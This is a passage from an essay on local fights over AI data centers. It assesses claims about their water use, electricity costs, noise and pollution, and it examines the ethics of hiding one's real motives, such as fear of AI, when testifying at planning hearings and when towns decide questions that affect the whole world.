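His critics are also right that companies have made the facts hard to get. Most disclose only a yearly total, often for all their data centers combined, so a town can't tell how much water its own data center uses on the hottest day. In 2021 the city of The Dalles fought a newspaper in court to keep Google's water use private as a "trade secret," and Google paid the city's legal fees. The city eventually released the records. *Data Centers Are Hogging This Town's Water* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes John DeVoe of WaterWatch, an environmental group, who said that Oregon has nearly 130 data centers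 and that for the most part "we don't know where they get their water from." A resident who guesses too high because nobody will give her the figure is in a very different position from Carla, who already has it.

A hearing about one building also can't easily cover the combined effect of many water users on a river. The Dalles gets almost 85 percent of its water from the Dog River, which has run dry before and feeds a basin where threatened salmon shelter from warm water. The city wants Congress to give it 150 acres of national forest so that it can more than triple the size of its reservoir. Owning the land would let it avoid a federal environmental review. City officials say the expansion isn't for Google, but opponents doubt this because the population has grown by only about 1,700 in 15 years. The mayor called the public broadcaster OPB's reporting on this inaccurate, but OPB stood by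 its story (OPB, 2026).

### Do data centers raise electricity bills?

Data centers can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so its customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour toward those costs. A new 300-megawatt campus then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the utility already has enough spare capacity, it spreads the same $1 billion over 12 billion kilowatt-hours, and the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If it has to spend another $400 million a year to serve the campus and charges all its customers equally, the charge rises to 11.7 cents.

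The best evidence that data centers can make electricity cheaper comes from a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study of states from 2019 to 2024. Prices tended to rise less, or even fall after inflation, in states where electricity use grew fastest. Masley cites this study against the claim that data centers drive up bills. But the study didn't separate data centers from other sources of growth in electricity use, and companies may choose to build where power is already cheap and plentiful. Its data also end before the biggest known price shock took effect.

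That shock came from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to commit to being available when demand is highest, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. For the year beginning in June 2025, the total cost jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, reran the auction without existing and expected data centers and concluded that they accounted for $9.3 billion of it. That is about $140 for each person in the region, although businesses pay much of it. Slow construction of new plants and the closure of old ones also contributed to the shortage. Masley suggests that people risk losing tax revenue over "a dollar per month," but that figure is still too low for this region.

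Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, shows how both findings can be right. The state legislature's research staff concluded in December 2024 that data centers had so far been paying their share of the costs. The staff also projected that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation, because the state would need so many new power plants and transmission lines.

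Regulators can reduce this risk by changing who pays. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission required large new data centers served by AEP Ohio to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. Without such a rule, other customers could end up paying for equipment built for a data center that closed early or never opened. Pete could therefore make a good argument about bills by asking the board who would pay for the new substation. To claim that the campus would double everyone's bill, he would need evidence that almost nobody has.

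### What the neighbors hear

Masley takes noise more seriously than most of the other complaints, and says that a low, constant hum at home would drive him crazy. He cites data center gas turbines in Ashburn, Virginia, that have been very loud for people living nearby. He has also stood near many data centers that were almost silent while running at full power. How much noise neighbors hear depends mainly on the cooling equipment, whether the site generates its own power, and how far away they live.

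Ordinary noise limits can miss the hum. Towns usually measure sound on a scale that gives little weight to low notes, because human ears are less sensitive to them. A 63-hertz tone with a true level of 65 decibels reads as about 39 on that scale, well under a limit of 50. Low notes also travel far and pass through walls, and a fan that runs all night doesn't let up the way traffic does. Walt could be telling the truth about his sleep even if the developer's study shows that the campus complies with the code.

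Outdoors, the sound of a single machine drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance from it doubles. A cooling unit that measures 70 decibels from 165 feet away would measure about 52 at Walt's house, a quarter of a mile from the site, and a good barrier could bring that under the limit. Someone who lives five miles away has much less reason to expect to hear anything. Levels like these can disturb sleep, but they are far too low to cause hearing loss, so it would be false to tell people near an ordinary data center that they will lose their hearing.

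### The turbines in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a huge data center in south Memphis in 2024, before the local grid could supply all the power it wanted. It brought in gas turbines to make up the difference. In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial images showing 35 of them. xAI had no air permit for any. The company and local officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment that didn't need a permit for the first year, which the law center disputed.

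The turbines gave off nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The American Lung Association had already given Shelby County an F for smog. The nearest neighborhoods, including Boxtown, are mostly Black and had lived with heavy industry for decades. In July 2025 the county health department granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions.

Nobody has measured precisely how much harm the turbines did. The law center, which was campaigning against them, estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they didn't measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. But the residents were right in their basic complaint that a company was burning large amounts of gas near their homes without the permit process that normally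 limits pollution. Even Masley called the added pollution unacceptable and said the communities lacked the political power to resist it.

Most data centers draw electricity from the grid rather than from a power plant on the property. They keep diesel generators for blackouts and run them briefly for testing. Diesel exhaust is harmful, and dozens of generators close together can be a concern, but running them for a few hours a month isn't comparable to running 35 turbines day and night. Before citing Memphis at a hearing, a speaker should check whether the application includes on-site turbines and how many hours the developer expects to run them.

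### How the common claims compare

The table includes one claim that developers make, because they can mislead a board too.

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence, or what to check |
|---|---|---|
| Some data centers need far more water on hot days than their yearly total suggests. | Well supported | Han and colleagues found peaks from about twice to more than 30 times the average. |
| Data centers have raised power costs in the PJM region. | Well supported | The market monitor attributed $9.3 billion to them in a single year's auction. |
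| A data center can comply with a noise limit and still keep neighbors awake. | Well supported | The usual scale gives little weight to low notes. |
| xAI's turbines added pollution to neighborhoods that already had too much. | Well supported | Even Masley agrees, though the amount of harm is uncertain. |
| This data center will strain our water supply. | Depends on the site | Compare its busiest day with the town's spare capacity. |
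| This data center will raise our electricity bills. | Depends on the site | Find out who pays for new plants and lines, and for how long. |
| We will hear it at night. | Depends on the site | Check the equipment, the distance, and whether the study covers low notes. |
| It will pollute our air. | Depends on the site | Look for on-site turbines and the expected hours for diesel generators. |
| A data center uses a thousand times as much water as a city. | False as usually stated | This came from confusing cubic meters with liters. |
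| Every chatbot question uses a bottle of water. | False as usually stated | Masley says the researcher behind it now puts the figure about 30 times lower. |
| AI is using up the country's water. | False as usually stated | All American data centers consumed about 0.2 percent of its freshwater in 2023, though some towns are short. |
| A closed loop means that a data center uses almost no water. | False as usually stated | The building may still evaporate water to release its heat. |

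## Is it deceptive to argue about noise or water when the real worry is AI?

Checking whether claims about noise or water are true doesn't fully settle whether a speaker is being deceptive, because people can mislead with a true claim or make an honest mistake about a figure. Owen is right about the fan noise, but he wouldn't have come for that alone, and some of his listeners would feel tricked if they found out. Whether they would have a fair complaint depends on what he led them to believe.

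### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021) roughly defines lying as knowingly saying something false with the intent to deceive, and deliberately misleading as saying something true with the intent to leave people with a false belief. For example, Saul would be lying if she said she was an expert on statistics. If she said, truthfully, that she had appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission panel, hoping people would conclude she was an expert, she would be misleading them.

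A review of Jennifer Saul's book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her more careful definition of lying, which doesn't require an intention to deceive. The speaker only has to say something she believes is false in a "warranting context," where she guarantees, openly or by implication, that she is telling the truth. In one of Saul's examples, a witness denies having seen a murder, although a camera recorded it and he knows that everyone in court knows he was there. He can't hope to fool anybody, but many people would still call his answer a lie. A planning hearing also seems to be a warranting context, at least for a specific figure such as gallons per day.

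Withholding, or leaving something out, is usually innocent, since nobody can say everything in three minutes, but it can also mislead. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) retells an old story about Saint Athanasius, whose persecutors met him on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He truthfully answered, "Not far away," and rowed past them without saying who he was.

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines bullshit as talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Someone who quotes a water figure from a leaflet because it sounds bad, without caring whether it is right, is bullshitting even if the figure is correct. Frankfurt thought that bullshitters always conceal what they are up to. Owen also conceals what he is up to, but he read the sound study first and wouldn't have called the fans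 loud if it had shown they were quiet.

Since everything Owen says is true, it matters whether misleading people is better than lying to them. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that it generally isn't. Webber (2023) summarizes her reasoning as being that lying and misleading can have the same intention and outcome, and much the same method. Defenders of the usual view that misleading is better, following one reading of Kant, reply that a misled listener draws the false conclusion herself and so shares the responsibility. Saul compares her to someone who is mugged while walking through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet, and whose carelessness doesn't make the mugger less guilty. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this comparison unsettling, because a listener has to form the false belief, whereas a mugging victim doesn't have to do anything to be mugged.

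That objection has some force against listeners who had reason to be suspicious and didn't ask. It has much less force at a county hearing, where most people have never met the speaker. The two kinds of deception still differ in practice. Neighbors who catch Owen misleading them can doubt his hints and still trust his figures, but if they catch Carla lying, they can't trust her figures or her hints. This makes Carla's conduct worse, but a speaker hasn't necessarily behaved well just because her words were true.

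### What listeners take for granted

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people routinely understand more than a speaker says. They assume the speaker is cooperating with them and ask why she mentioned this fact and not another. If a stranger spends all his time at the microphone on fan noise, listeners will naturally conclude that the noise bothers him.

Someone who objects to noise can convey that her claim is true, that noise is why she objects, and that quieter fans would satisfy her. She vouches for the claim's truth whenever she makes it seriously, but her wording determines what she conveys about her motives. If she says "The study predicts 58 decibels and the limit is 50," she is only reporting facts about the noise. An acoustic engineer could testify to the same facts without anyone supposing that the noise would bother her personally. But "I can't face lying awake to that hum"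 is a claim about the speaker's own feelings, and Owen would be lying if he said it.

Grice noticed that a speaker can cancel something she has only implied. Owen could say, "The fans will break the limit, though I came because I'm afraid of AI," without contradicting himself. So he hasn't lied about his motive when he leaves out the second half. But if hearing it would surprise everyone in the room, they had been assuming he had a different motive, and he may have been counting on that.

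People who attend a lot of planning hearings are less likely to assume that a speaker's stated objection is his main concern. They have heard homeowners complain about traffic when they were really worried about property values, or about the kind of people who might move into new apartments. They know that speakers choose objections the board can consider. This weakens any implication about Owen's motives but doesn't remove it, because a board member who suspects another motive will probably guess that he owns land nearby and is unlikely to guess that he fears human extinction. Walt's neighbors, who are at their first hearing, may not suspect another motive at all.

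A person who shows that a data center plan breaks the noise limit hasn't promised to support a plan that meets it, so listeners have little reason to assume that quieter fans would satisfy her. They have more reason to assume so if she asks for a noise condition or discusses one with the developer.

### Would quieter fans change her mind?

The idea of a true objection comes from *Is That Your True Rejection?*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk. People who heard his ideas about superintelligence would ask why they should believe someone without a PhD, and some advised him to get one. He thought this would be a waste of time, because they had rejected his ideas at once for sounding like science fiction and only afterward looked for a justification. If he came back with a doctorate, he expected them to say that lots of people have doctorates and that he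 should return when he had tenure at a major university. He likewise warns new businesses that adding a feature a potential customer says is missing may not win that customer.

Yudkowsky uses the "true" reason to mean whatever was decisive when the person first rejected the idea. For a zoning dispute, it is more useful to ask what would change the speaker's mind now, which may be different. Denise may have turned against the campus because of AI and learned about the fans a month later, but by the night of the hearing the fans might be enough to keep her opposed.

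The test also needs care when a person has more than one reason, as a commenter on the essay pointed out. Suppose Denise opposes the campus whenever her objections outweigh what she expects to gain from it, and the gain has a weight of 4. If the noise and her fear of AI each weigh 6, quieter fans won't win her over, and neither will a promise to store hospital records there instead of training AI. A crude version of the test would wrongly imply that neither is her true objection, even though either is enough on its own to make her oppose the campus. If they each weigh 3, she opposes it only because of the two together, and removing either one would win her over. For Owen, the noise might weigh 1 and AI 9, so with the same expected gain, only removing the AI objection would win him over.

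So it helps to ask whether removing a stated objection would change the speaker's mind, and whether that objection would be enough on its own. When both weights are 6, Denise can honestly tell the board that the noise alone is reason enough for her to oppose the campus. When both are 3, she can honestly say that the noise bothers her and that fixing it would satisfy her, but not that she would oppose the campus over the noise alone. Owen can't honestly say that the noise alone would be enough for him to oppose the campus, or that fixing it would satisfy him.

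If the developer installs quieter fans, people who keep objecting will look insincere, even though some of them are sincere. Walt may doubt that the new fans will be as quiet as the developer claims, or he may have just learned about the diesel generators. Yudkowsky warns that conversations tend to break down when people publicly psychoanalyze each other. He thinks it is fair to ask humbly whether the stated reason is the true one, and to leave the more embarrassing possibilities to the other person's conscience. A board chair could ask each speaker, "If an independent engineer confirms that you won't hear the data center, will you still oppose it?" Denise could answer, "Yes, I have other reasons," and keep those reasons to herself without deceiving anyone.

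### When people start to bargain

Owen's motive makes little difference to a board voting only on whether the campus meets the noise limit, because the predicted level is 58 decibels whether he is worried about sleep or extinction.

Hiding the real worry matters much more when people bargain. Suppose the county is likely to approve the campus, and the developer offers to spend $6 million on quieter fans and a sound barrier if the opponents agree not to appeal. Avoiding a year of delay is worth far more than $6 million to the developer, and the offer gives Walt everything he wanted. But if Owen is negotiating for the opponents and has let everyone believe he is there about the noise when his real worry is AI, he has a reason to wreck the deal. He could insist on 30 decibels, knowing that the developer can't achieve it, and Walt might lose the barrier without ever learning why. Or he could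 accept the offer and have his group file an appeal about traffic the next week. The developer would have paid and still faced an appeal, and it would be less willing to make such an offer to people like Walt in the next county.

Bargaining doesn't require people to reveal everything. Someone selling a house doesn't tell buyers the lowest price she would take, and nobody considers that dishonest. But she would be dishonest if she invited offers and negotiated for weeks with no intention of selling at any price. Owen is dishonest in the same way if he hides that nothing the developer can offer would satisfy him.

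Bargaining for one's own interests at a public meeting isn't shameful. Mansbridge argues in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* that self-interest and negotiation have a legitimate place in democratic discussion, and that almost any shared question that affects who gets what will produce conflicts of interest. Walt's wish to sleep is such an interest, and a fair deal has to take account of it, which is hard if the person speaking for him wants something else.

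A written agreement can reduce the problem. If Owen's group signs a promise not to appeal and keeps it, the developer gets what it bargained for and isn't harmed by Owen's private opinion of AI.

### The case for letting speakers keep quiet

Owen's defenders can point out that the rules of a permit hearing seldom let the board act on his real reason. A defense lawyer who believes her client is innocent may still argue only that the police searched his house illegally, because that argument will win. People don't generally call her a liar for leaving out his innocence, even though she cares about it more.

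Comparing Owen to a lawyer works up to a point. The lawyer doesn't mislead anyone about her role, because the whole courtroom knows whom she represents. Owen can claim the same excuse if he begins by giving his name and his employer's, but not if he lets people take him for a worried neighbor.

His defenders would add that arguments should be judged on their merits. If the plan breaks the noise limit, the board should act on that even if the person who noticed works for a rival developer. Ignoring the evidence because of Owen's motives would be a mistake, and Walt would suffer for it. This is convincing for anything the board can check. But listeners at hearings have to take some testimony on trust, such as how badly a hum at another site affected the speaker, and then they have good reason to want to know what the speaker hopes to achieve.

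Philosophers have examined a similar problem under the name of public reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes this as the idea that political principles must be justifiable to everyone they apply to. Many philosophers think people should justify a law to each other with reasons they can all share. In *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, Billingham argues that people can support the same law for different reasons. On this view, Walt can back a refusal for the sake of his sleep and Owen for the sake of humanity, and neither has to adopt the other's reason.

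Billingham does object to citizens supporting a law when they know that others have no good reason to accept it. In his example, Betty supports a law because of information that Alf knows is false. If Alf takes advantage of her mistake, he manipulates her, even though she supports the law willingly. Carla likewise manipulates anyone who believes her about the water. Owen doesn't manipulate Walt, because he knows that Walt has a good reason to oppose the campus.

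Another philosopher, Jonathan Quong, objects that people can't sincerely rely on reasons they reject. Billingham answers with the case of Deborah, who doesn't accept the authority of the Torah but can see that Charles, who does, has a reason not to eat pork. Owen doesn't need this defense, since he agrees with Walt about the noise. It also wouldn't help a campaigner who stays silent while her allies repeat the thousandfold error about water, because Billingham judges what people have reason to accept as if they had corrected obvious mistakes in their thinking and learned the relevant, easily found facts. If she knows her allies would change their minds after seeing the real figure, she is exploiting them.

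In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), the philosopher John Rawls allowed people to argue from premises they don't hold. For instance, an atheist might argue to a religious neighbor that the neighbor's own faith supports toleration. Rawls called this reasoning from conjecture, and he required the speaker to explain openly what she was doing and admit that she didn't share the premises. Schwartzman has developed the idea and defended it against the charge of insincerity. Owen could follow Rawls's advice by saying, "I came because AI frightens me. You may not feel that way, but if you care about sleeping at night, you should look at this study." Rawls's approval depends on the first sentence, which Owen leaves out. Rawls was also mainly concerned with constitutional questions and basic justice, so applying his view to a rezoning is a stretch.

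The political theorist Jon Elster offered a more cynical defense, based on what he called the "civilizing force of hypocrisy." He argued that people who speak in public have to give reasons that others could accept, even when their real reasons are selfish, and then find it embarrassing to abandon those reasons when they become inconvenient. A speaker who demands a 50-decibel limit will look foolish if she opposes a campus that meets it or defends a noisier factory owned by a friend. The county may end up with a decent noise rule that protects Walt, whatever anyone's motives were. But this works only on people who care about looking consistent in front of the same audience. It constrains Denise, who will see these neighbors for years, more than Owen, who can raise noise in one county and traffic in the next with few people noticing.

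We can also worry too much about sincerity. In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, Chrisman distinguishes sincerely saying what one thinks from "discursive integrity," which is roughly standing by one's claims and answering for them. He thinks sincerity is valuable but doubts that its absence is the main obstacle to constructive debate. If Owen answers questions about the sound study and admits when he is wrong, he may do less damage to a hearing than a sincere resident who won't look at it.

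### The case for saying what the real worry is

Schwartzman has made one of the more thorough arguments for sincerity, though he was writing about judges. He argued that because the state enforces judges' decisions, judges owe an explanation to the people who have to obey them. If a judge publishes reasons they don't believe, the public can't examine, challenge or improve the actual grounds for the decision. In a later article, *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011), he argued that citizens also have a duty of sincerity. According to the profile *Micah J. Schwartzman*, he considers sincerity, candor and truthfulness crucial to the integrity of political and legal life.

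This argument applies well to board members, who exercise public power, and less well to Owen, who has three minutes to speak and no vote. Schwartzman also asks for less than it may seem. He imagines a judge who thinks either of two legal reasons is enough to decide a case. The judge prefers the first, but his two colleagues reject it, so he writes an opinion that relies on the second and doesn't mention the first. Schwartzman considers this judge sincere. The judge is also candid if candor means giving enough information to avoid knowingly misleading people about the decision, but not if it means disclosing everything he considers relevant.

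Owen is like this judge if he believes that 58 decibels is a good enough reason to refuse the campus. He may prefer another reason, but he would defend the one he gives. If he thinks the noise is trivial and would approve an equally loud hospital, he is telling the truth about the fans but is insincere when he presents their noise as grounds for refusal.

The political scientist Michael Neblo asks for more than Schwartzman does. In *Motive Matters*, he describes a person who opposes affirmative action because she dislikes Black people, and who would otherwise oppose it less or not at all. She may have excellent arguments, but he doesn't think she is reasoning with her fellow citizens in the way public debate requires. He distinguishes between people who disagree "for good reasons" and those who merely disagree "with good reasons."

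Owen's stated reason for opposing the campus isn't his real one, so he seems to fail this standard too. But much of what is wrong with the person in Neblo's example is her racism. Owen's hidden reason is a concern for everyone's survival, including the residents'. They might think that concern is silly, but they would hardly be ashamed to have voted with someone who held it. The example is therefore better evidence that some motives are bad than that all unstated motives are bad.

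The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed another test in *Lying* (1978), which is whether people could defend a deceptive practice in public, to a reasonable audience that includes those it would deceive. Some secrets can pass. The public can openly agree that police may use unmarked cars without knowing which cars they are. Owen's group might say on its website, "Our members sometimes testify about noise and water, because boards can act on those things, and we check every figure." Many residents would probably accept that. It is much harder to imagine them accepting "We set up residents' associations and keep quiet about who pays for them."

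Residents also have an interest in knowing what would settle the dispute. *Discursive Integrity and Responsible Public Debate*, the published version of Chrisman's article, quotes the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's view that reliable, sincere speech makes it possible to know other people and the world, and to trust each other. If everyone who fears AI talks about fan noise, the county may spend a year and a large consulting fee on the fans, and people will still be angry. Nobody at the hearing can consider the fear, ask Owen what it is based on, or tell him it is unfounded.

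Owen's best reply is that residents lose little by not knowing he is worried about AI, because the law would have stopped the board from considering that worry anyway. This is a reasonable defense at a permit hearing. It is weaker at a rezoning, where elected members can weigh almost anything, and it fails when he talks to neighbors over coffee, because no rule stops him from mentioning AI.

### The five speakers

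Walt does nothing wrong, because noise is his only reason for opposing the data center. He isn't responsible for the motives of people who agree with him, and he doesn't have to prove that he is a real neighbor with no hidden agenda just because Owen exists.

Denise doesn't deceive anyone either, provided the fans alone would make her object. In this invented case they probably would, since she expects them to keep her awake. Nobody at a hearing has a duty to list every fear. But if someone asks whether quieter fans would satisfy her, she has to answer truthfully or decline to answer. If she says yes while knowing she would keep fighting because of AI, she is lying, even though everything else she said about the fans was true.

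Owen's case is the hardest, and it depends on whether he lets people rely on a false belief about what he wants. He hasn't lied. If he names his employer, sticks to what the study shows, and believes that so much noise is a good reason to refuse the campus, he is acting much like a volunteer expert witness, and there is little to object to. He becomes deceptive if he poses as a neighbor, says he came because of the noise, or negotiates conditions he knows won't satisfy him. Someone who thinks every speaker owes the public his main reason will judge him more harshly. But under that rule, much ordinary political speech would also be wrong, including that of a homeowner who mentions traffic but not the value of her house.

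Carla is lying. She has seen the application in her bag, so she knows the five-million-gallon figure is wrong, and she wants the board to believe it. Her fear of AI is irrelevant, since a farmer who told the same lie to protect his view would be just as dishonest. If she had never seen the application and had repeated the figure from a source she had good reason to trust, she would have made an honest mistake. If she hadn't cared whether the figure was right, her claim would have been bullshit. She would still be lying even if the danger of extinction could excuse it, as some people may think.

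Pete is deceptive because he hides the donor and changes the subject when people ask, even if he is right about every electricity bill he mentions. People assume that residents fund a residents' association and set its priorities, and he relies on that assumption. The members have a stronger complaint than the board does, because they have given their names and evenings to a campaign whose main funder wants something they have never discussed. The same would be true if the donor were a rival developer trying to keep a competitor out of the county.

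Pete could fix this without naming the donor. Some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a job in the AI industry. He could print on the leaflet, "Most of our funding comes from an out-of-state donor who is worried about AI risk and has asked us not to give a name." Residents could then decide whether they still wanted to get on the bus.

### Developers who hide who they are

Developers also keep secrets. In 2018, officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data center proposed by a company called Sharka LLC. The city declined to say who was behind Sharka, then revealed two months later that it was Google, as Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in *The Washington Post* in 2019. Officials elsewhere have signed nondisclosure agreements that forbid them to tell the public what they know about a project.

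A company can have an acceptable reason to buy land through a shell company, a separate firm with an unrevealing name. If landowners learn that one of the richest companies in the world wants their field, they will raise the price. Buyers and sellers expect each other to withhold some information, and a seller who got a price she was happy with has not been wronged much. But this reason mostly disappears once the company has secured the land. By the time of the hearing, the secrecy keeps information from residents, who want to know whether the operator has kept its promises in other towns or how it cools its buildings.

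A developer who presents a shell company as an ordinary local business is deceiving people, by the same standard that condemns Pete. It would be more honest to say, "A large technology company will use this site, and we have agreed not to name it." In Schwartzman's terms for judges, that statement could be enough to avoid misleading people while falling well short of disclosing everything relevant. Residents could fairly complain that the developer was withholding something they needed, and the board could wait for the name.

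Developers also use true statements to mislead. A representative does what Saul describes if he says "closed loop" to make people think the building uses almost no water when he knows it uses more, or if he quotes a yearly total to hide peak use on hot days.

A developer's lawyer will talk about jobs and tax revenue, which are almost never the reason the company wants to build. These are proxy arguments in much the same sense as Owen's, but they mislead nobody about the company's motive, because everyone knows it wants to make money. Few people at the hearing could guess why Owen came. If it became common knowledge that people who fear AI testify about noise, his silence about AI would mislead people less.

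Officials who sign nondisclosure agreements have a greater duty to be open than anyone who speaks at a public hearing, because they decide how to use public power. Schwartzman's reasons for expecting sincerity from judges apply to them fairly directly. An official may need to protect a genuine trade secret for a few months, but a county that withholds the operator's name until after the vote asks residents to comment on the project without a fact that could change their minds.

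None of this entitles opponents to deceive in return. Carla's lie might hurt the developer, but it misleads board members and her own allies, who didn't sign the nondisclosure agreement.

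## Should a town be able to block infrastructure that affects the whole world?

Even if every speaker at the invented hearing were candid, the county would face a hard question. Suppose Denise and Owen say they fear AI, and the board agrees and for that reason refuses to rezone the farmland. Officials elected by a few thousand people would then be trying to decide for about eight billion.

Who may decide, on what grounds, and for whom are separate questions. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, the political theorist David Miller draws a related distinction between who belongs to the deciding group, which issues it may take up, and where and to whom its decisions apply. He thinks most writers have focused too narrowly on who gets a vote. Even if a county's voters are the right people to decide how much noise their neighbors have to put up with, it doesn't follow that they may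 refuse a data center because of worries about AI, or that their choice should affect what people in other countries can use.

### Everyone affected, or everyone bound by the law?

People usually vote together because they live in the same place. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argues that location matters because people who live close together tend to affect each other's lives, so everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say. The main rival view is that people should have a say in the laws they have to obey. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, calls these the all-affected and all-subjected principles and considers them the leading views.

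Goodin illustrated the difference with a national fishing quota, which binds only the country's own fishermen but affects foreign ones too. A county's refusal of a data center likewise binds only people who want to build there, but affects the company's customers abroad, the next county on the developer's list and, if Denise is right about AI, everyone alive.

Goodin also found a logical problem with giving a vote only to people whom a decision actually affects: nobody can know who they are until the decision is made. A model trained at the campus might harm people in Kenya, for example, but only if the county approves the campus. He therefore included everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. He accepted that this would ideally mean giving "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere." Since that can't happen, he suggested that outsiders could receive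 compensation under international law for the harm they suffer. This might work for polluted air, but not for human extinction, because there would be nobody left to compensate.

Goodin made a more practical proposal in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). Neighbors deal with each other often and on many subjects, so distance used to be a good guide to who affects whom. Goodin thinks it has become a poor one. He would leave local matters to local voters and create a higher tier of government, with its own elections, for matters that cross borders. Under this arrangement, the county would decide about a data center's noise, and a much larger body would decide about frontier models.

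Owen can reply that no such body is deciding about frontier models, so somebody else has to. But Goodin's scheme doesn't obviously help him. It allows a higher level of government to step in when a lower one can't or won't act, but it has no similar provision for a county when Congress fails to act.

Other theorists would rather not extend the vote at all. Song, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that the state should mark the limits of the voting public, and that people who want to include everyone affected pay too little attention to what democracy needs to work. On that view, a country's voters look better placed than a county's to make policy on AI. Saunders, in *Defining the demos*, proposes limiting what a group may do to outsiders instead of giving them votes. A town could then run its own affairs as a person runs her own life, as long as it doesn't injure others.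 This rule is easier to apply to a planning board, which can't give the whole world a vote but can consider whether its decision would hurt someone.

### Outsiders could lose either way

Someone who fears AI can use the all-affected principle to defend a town's refusal, because a catastrophe would kill outsiders who had no vote. But the refusal would also deprive outsiders of any good the models might have done, such as helping researchers find a medicine two years sooner. The principle gives both groups a claim to be heard but no way to decide between them.

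Some philosophers would give more influence to people with more at stake. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, thinks this fits democracy best if democracy's purpose is to add up people's interests. Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* that the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend only on how much the decision affects her.

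But the answer then depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose the invented campus would cost each of 2,000 residents $20,000 in lost sleep and property value, or $40 million in total. It would bring everyone else on Earth an average benefit of ten cents, or $800 million, which is twenty times the residents' loss. Now suppose the campus also raises the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million. That is 80 expected deaths among people now alive, and if each life counts for $10 million, the expected harm equals the whole benefit. At one in ten million, the harm is ten times the benefit, and at one in a billion it is a tenth. No expert can tell these probabilities apart for a single building. Whatever the right number is, Walt's sleep hardly affects the total, and many people would consider that a good reason not to decide this way.

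Goodin warns that people would exaggerate their stakes if that earned them more votes. He defends one vote per person by arguing that someone with little at stake in one issue will have more at stake in another, so things roughly even out. He admits that this may not work for a body with a single job, such as a water board. A referendum on one data center has the same problem, because someone the fans would keep awake gets the same vote as someone twenty miles away who would notice only the tax revenue.

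Outsiders can have a say without having a vote. In the same collection, the political theorist Mark Warren points out that people can influence decisions through argument, protest, advocacy groups and the courts, which often work across borders. He thinks that the more a decision affects a person's essential interests, the stronger her claim to be included should be. This is a good defense of Owen's right to address a board in a county where he doesn't live, but it gives him no right to pass as a resident.

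### The case for letting the town decide

Residents live with the noise, the traffic and any pollution, and they can't easily move away when a data center is built next door. Even Goodin thinks nearness remains roughly the right basis for many decisions. Taking the decision away from residents would also repeat an old injustice. Black environmental activists have long demanded both protection from pollution and a real say in whether polluting facilities are built near them. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color, and it connects the current opposition with the Black-led groups that challenged xAI in Memphis.

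The writer and organizer Astra Taylor and her co-author Saul Levin defend local opposition on much broader grounds. They called it a "critical new front in the fight against tech-enabled authoritarianism" in a May 2026 *Guardian* essay, according to The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?*. They think people can also use a land dispute to oppose deepfakes, drone strikes and software that takes people's jobs. Critics of proxy arguments object to something close to this, but Taylor and Levin stated their wider aims openly in a national newspaper.

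Taylor likes the idea of democratic control over AI, but she thinks ordinary people need leverage to get it, because they have no direct line to the president and no millions to spend on lobbying. She says in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance* that data centers give them "local chokepoints" where they can meet and refuse. Lila Shroff makes a similar point in *The Atlantic*, as quoted by The Week. Opponents may be unable to stop Anthropic from distributing its Claude model, she writes, but they can raise concerns about a new building at a city council meeting.

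The case for letting a town block a data center is strongest when the town is compared with the company. If it is wrong for 2,000 voters to decide for the world, it seems worse for a few executives to do so. Nobody elected them, and no foreign government or neighboring town gets a hearing before they train a more powerful model. A town's mistake is also easier to correct, since a rejected developer can apply elsewhere or come back in two years, whereas a company that loses control of a model may not be able to regain it.

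The comparison shows that executives lack the authority to decide for everyone, but not that the town has it. Taylor mostly avoids this problem because she values the veto as a way to pressure national politicians, who could then pass regulations or guarantee people jobs. The less likely they are to do so, the weaker her argument is. If local refusals never lead to national rules, AI policy will depend on which counties happened to have well-organized opponents.

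### What a local veto costs other people

A few hundred people can decide a local vote on AI infrastructure. Harwood, North Dakota, has about 940 residents, and 430 of them voted in November 2026 on a measure aimed at a $3 billion AI campus already under construction, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America, Exactly One* (2026), which draws on reporting by Fortune. The measure would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. It failed by 325 votes to 105, so it would have passed if 111 opponents had switched sides.

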